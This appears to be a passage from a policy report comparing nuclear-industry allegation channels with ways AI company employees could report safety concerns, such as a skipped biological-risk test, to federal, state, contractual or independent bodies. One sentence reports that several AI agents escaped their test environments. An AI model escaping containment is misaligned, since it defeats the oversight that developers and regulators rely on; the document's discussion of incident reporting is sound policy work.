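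Test results can be dangerous too. If a model helped with a biological weapon during a test, the record may contain some of that help, and an engineer who emails it could do real harm while trying to prevent it. In this case she doesn't need to send such a record, because the best evidence that nobody ran a test is the company's log of which tests ran and when. An office could probably store that log without much danger. Its intake form should request the log first and include an instruction not to send the test questions or the model's answers.

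Trade secrets are a different problem, because a test record might show a competitor how the company trains its models or how far ahead it is. The NRC keeps proprietary information out of its allegation database. The engineer has some protection under federal trade secret law, which gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity may not help her if she is reporting something dangerous but legal.

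AI has no equivalent of Safeguards Information, which the NRC can restrict even when a private company produced it. A nuclear plant guard with a concern can find out how to send it and who may read it. An AI engineer has confidentiality rules that her employer wrote partly to keep information inside the company. If she breaks them, an outsider may struggle to tell whether she acted carefully.

An office could solve part of this problem on its own by setting up an encrypted website, limiting who reads the reports and keeping the most sensitive evidence at the company. But it would need legislation to bind the employees and outside experts who handle the information.

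Congress might go further and classify AI research, as it did with sensitive nuclear research. This would raise serious First Amendment problems, because the government might have to stop people from publishing their work. It is also unsettled whether model weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should include free speech protections either way. A narrower law about how to handle evidence in an employee's report would be easier to defend.

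### Does Washington already license AI models?

No statute requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, but in practice the federal government has held up two companies' models since June 2026.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The public lost access as well.

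Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration approved a wider launch, according to a news report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it.

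Adam Conner, the center's vice president for technology policy, considers this the functional equivalent of licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, he points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, which is not a critic of the administration, also describes the executive order as creating an involuntary licensing system in practice.

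The order against Anthropic has an uncertain legal basis. It relied on export control law, which usually governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog is more sceptical, because someone using a model over the internet receives its answers but never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a user can train a copy of the model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Even if a court accepted that reply, the administration could not impose a general licensing requirement without support from a statute, as Just Security argues.

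So the premise of the comparison is partly wrong. Someone in Washington may well be able to quickly stop the engineer's company from releasing its model on 15 March. If the engineer told the right official about the missing test, the official might ask the company to wait, and the company would have good reason to agree.

But the official wouldn't have to do anything. The NRC's late-filed procedure works because the staff must make certain findings, and anyone can see roughly what they are. Under an unpublished framework, the engineer can't know whether a missing biological weapons test matters to the government's decision. The next company can't learn much from past cases either. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic got the controls lifted by privately agreeing to conditions such as looking for security risks, reporting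 malicious activity and coordinating with the government on future models.

The government's response might also be too strong. An engineer who wants her company to run one test may keep quiet if she thinks the government might shut down the whole product. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests it is partly a way to punish Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the administration. If employees suspect the same, they will worry about who might use their reports, and for what. An order like the one in June could even take away an employee's evidence, because a foreign engineer at Anthropic would have lost access to the models that worried her.

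The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also demand answers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands to each company run to 50 pages and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency has since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

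The FTC relies on its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. If the engineer's company told customers it had tested the model for biological risks, the missing test could make that statement deceptive. The agency can then compel the company to hand over its records, which is most of what she needs.

If the company never mentioned the test to customers, the FTC has a much weaker case. It would probably have to argue that releasing the model untested was unfair to them, which is harder to prove. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It also chooses its own investigations, so it could find the engineer's report convincing and still investigate something else instead.

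### Four places to put the channel

A legislature could give an AI office every power the NRC has. Until one does, there are four main alternatives. The table shows roughly what each could do under existing law if someone set it up and paid for it.

| | Federal technical unit | State office | Government contract terms | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for judging a report | Its own guidance or the company's framework | The company's framework, which is binding in California | Whatever the contract requires | Whatever the company accepts |
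| Access to records and models | By agreement | Records, by the attorney general's subpoena | If the contract allows it | If the company allows it |
| Expert staff | Yes | Probably few | Depends on the agency buying the model | Yes, with enough money |
| Penalty | None of its own | A fine, through the attorney general | Lost payments or a lost contract | Mainly bad publicity |
| Power to delay a release | Only through another part of the government | Only through a court | Usually only for the government's own use | If the company has promised to wait |

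A technical unit in the federal government would be best at understanding the evidence. The obvious choice is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff could quickly tell whether the missing test was a formality or the main evidence that the model was safe. People with security clearances could also compare her account with classified information about biological threats.

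A company that cooperates voluntarily could respond to an awkward question by cooperating less. After several AI agents had escaped their test environments, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary company reports had proven insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents. Congress could give a technical unit those powers without requiring licences. It would also have to decide whether to put the unit in a department that promotes American AI companies, which would combine promotion and oversight as the old Atomic Energy Commission did.

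A state office would have the clearest legal standard to enforce. California considered creating one in 2024. A draft of SB 1047 would have had developers report safety incidents to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department, according to a summary from the California Legislature. The governor vetoed the bill, and its replacement, SB 53, is much narrower and relies on transparency.

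Even a small technical team in the attorney general's office would improve the engineer's position a great deal. It could read her report, identify the relevant promise in the company's framework and tell the lawyers which log to request. It would have trouble with classified evidence, and probably with matching industry salaries. Congress could also override state AI laws, which makes it harder to recruit good people. Still, a state could set up such a team soon, mostly with powers it already has.

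Contract terms would copy DOE's approach. A federal agency that buys access to a model could require the developer to run an independent reporting channel, answer questions about safety concerns and open its test records to inspectors. A federal law already protects employees of most government contractors when they report certain dangers and violations, so engineers whose companies sell to the government may have more protection than they realize.

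A customer has its own interests. At Hanford, DOE needed the project finished. An AI customer may badly want the new model, and sometimes it may even want fewer safeguards. According to Transformer, the administration's dispute with Anthropic began when the company tried to insist on limits to the military use of its models. The Center for American Progress reports that the government has been fighting in court to designate the company a supply chain risk. If the reporting channel exists only in the contract, a dispute like this one could end it when employees may have the most to report. Contract terms would therefore be more useful as a supplement to another channel than as a replacement for it.

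An independent body could start without legislation if the companies agreed to it. It could also consider dangers that don't involve breaking a law, and its staff could examine the evidence on the companies' own machines. The Hanford Concerns Council showed that companies will sometimes commit in advance to accept an outside group's recommendations.

Six companies have promised under the White House accord to hire external auditors, which is a related arrangement, though Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one because an auditor who wants the contract renewed next year has a reason to be lenient.

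A better agreement would fix the body's funding for several years and stop any one company from choosing its members. The company would promise not to punish employees who take concerns to the body. It could also promise to delay a release for, say, ten days if the body found that a report cast serious doubt on a required test. This would be a private version of the NRC's late-filed procedure. If the company put the promise in its published framework, California could probably penalize a breach, at least until the company revised the framework.

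I expect the state office to be most useful to the engineer if the company resists, and the independent body if the company is willing to cooperate.

 

### How many reports would there be?

An AI office might not need to be large. Nuclear reporting rates give a rough idea of its workload, though the calculation depends on some guesses.

The median nuclear site had three allegations from onsite sources in 2024, or two if sites with none are included. A typical site is assumed to have 900 people, the midpoint of the NRC's middle size band of 800 to 1,000. Saint Lucie's 20 allegations serve as a high estimate. Between 10,000 and 30,000 people at the frontier developers are assumed to work on the models or close to them.

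| Nuclear rate | Reports per 1,000 workers a year | With 10,000 AI workers | With 30,000 AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median site, counting zeros | 2.2 | 22 | 67 |
| Median site, as the NRC calculates it | 3.3 | 33 | 100 |
| Saint Lucie in 2024 | 22 | 222 | 667 |

The NRC's old figures also allow a rough estimate of the workload. In fiscal year 2002 its technical staff spent about 32,500 hours on allegations, and the agency measured its closure times on 467 technical allegations, which works out to about 70 hours each. At 1,800 working hours a year, 33 to 100 reports would need between one and four full-time technical staff. If every AI company generated reports at Saint Lucie's rate, the office would need between nine and 26. It would also need investigators, lawyers and coordinators.

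The true number could be well outside these ranges. AI employees have no long-established channel, and many have never heard of the ones that exist, which would keep the number down at first. But more than 1,300 of them signed a letter in July, so many are willing to speak out. AI reports may also take longer to check, especially if the office has to repeat a test instead of reading a log.

Reports from the public could be a bigger problem. The NRC receives reports about radioactive pendants, and an AI office would receive complaints from people who are angry with a chatbot. Without a separate form for these complaints, staff would have to search through thousands of them to find an engineer's report.

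### Is nuclear power a poor model?

Reactors change slowly, and engineers have had decades to agree on how to test a generator. AI developers release new models every few months and often disagree about what a test result means. In 2002 the NRC gave itself 150 days to close most technical allegations. An AI office working at that speed would often be investigating a model its developer had already replaced.

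Nuclear regulation also has a reputation for making reactors slow and expensive to build. If an employee's report could delay an AI release, somebody might file one to win an internal argument or hurt a manager. A delay could cost a company a great deal, and foreign competitors would not have to wait. The nuclear record is not good enough to make these drawbacks easy to accept. The allegation program missed the hole at Davis-Besse, and the NRC rarely confirms that an employer has retaliated.

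Most of this is an argument against licensing AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors, and a much weaker one against handling employees' reports the way the NRC does. A coordinator, a review board and a letter to the engineer would not delay a release. An AI office could also work faster than the NRC usually does, as the NRC does when a danger is urgent. Even the late-filed procedure requires only that officials consider an allegation before they decide, and they can reject a weak one.

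The concern about speed also applies to the alternatives, since a lawsuit or a new statute would take longer than 150 days. If a company releases models every few months, its employees need an office that can answer a simple factual question in a week.

The objection about disagreement is harder to answer. The nuclear comparison works well if the engineer reports that nobody ran a test, because an investigator can check the logs, but less well if she reports that the test measured the wrong thing. The plant's engineers and the NRC's mostly agree on what a backup generator has to do, but two AI specialists could read the same test and disagree in good faith about whether it shows that a model is safe. An office could ask outside experts to review the dispute and send her their reasons, much as DOE and the NRC do when their own engineers object to a decision. Even then, it would often have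 to close the case without knowing who was right.
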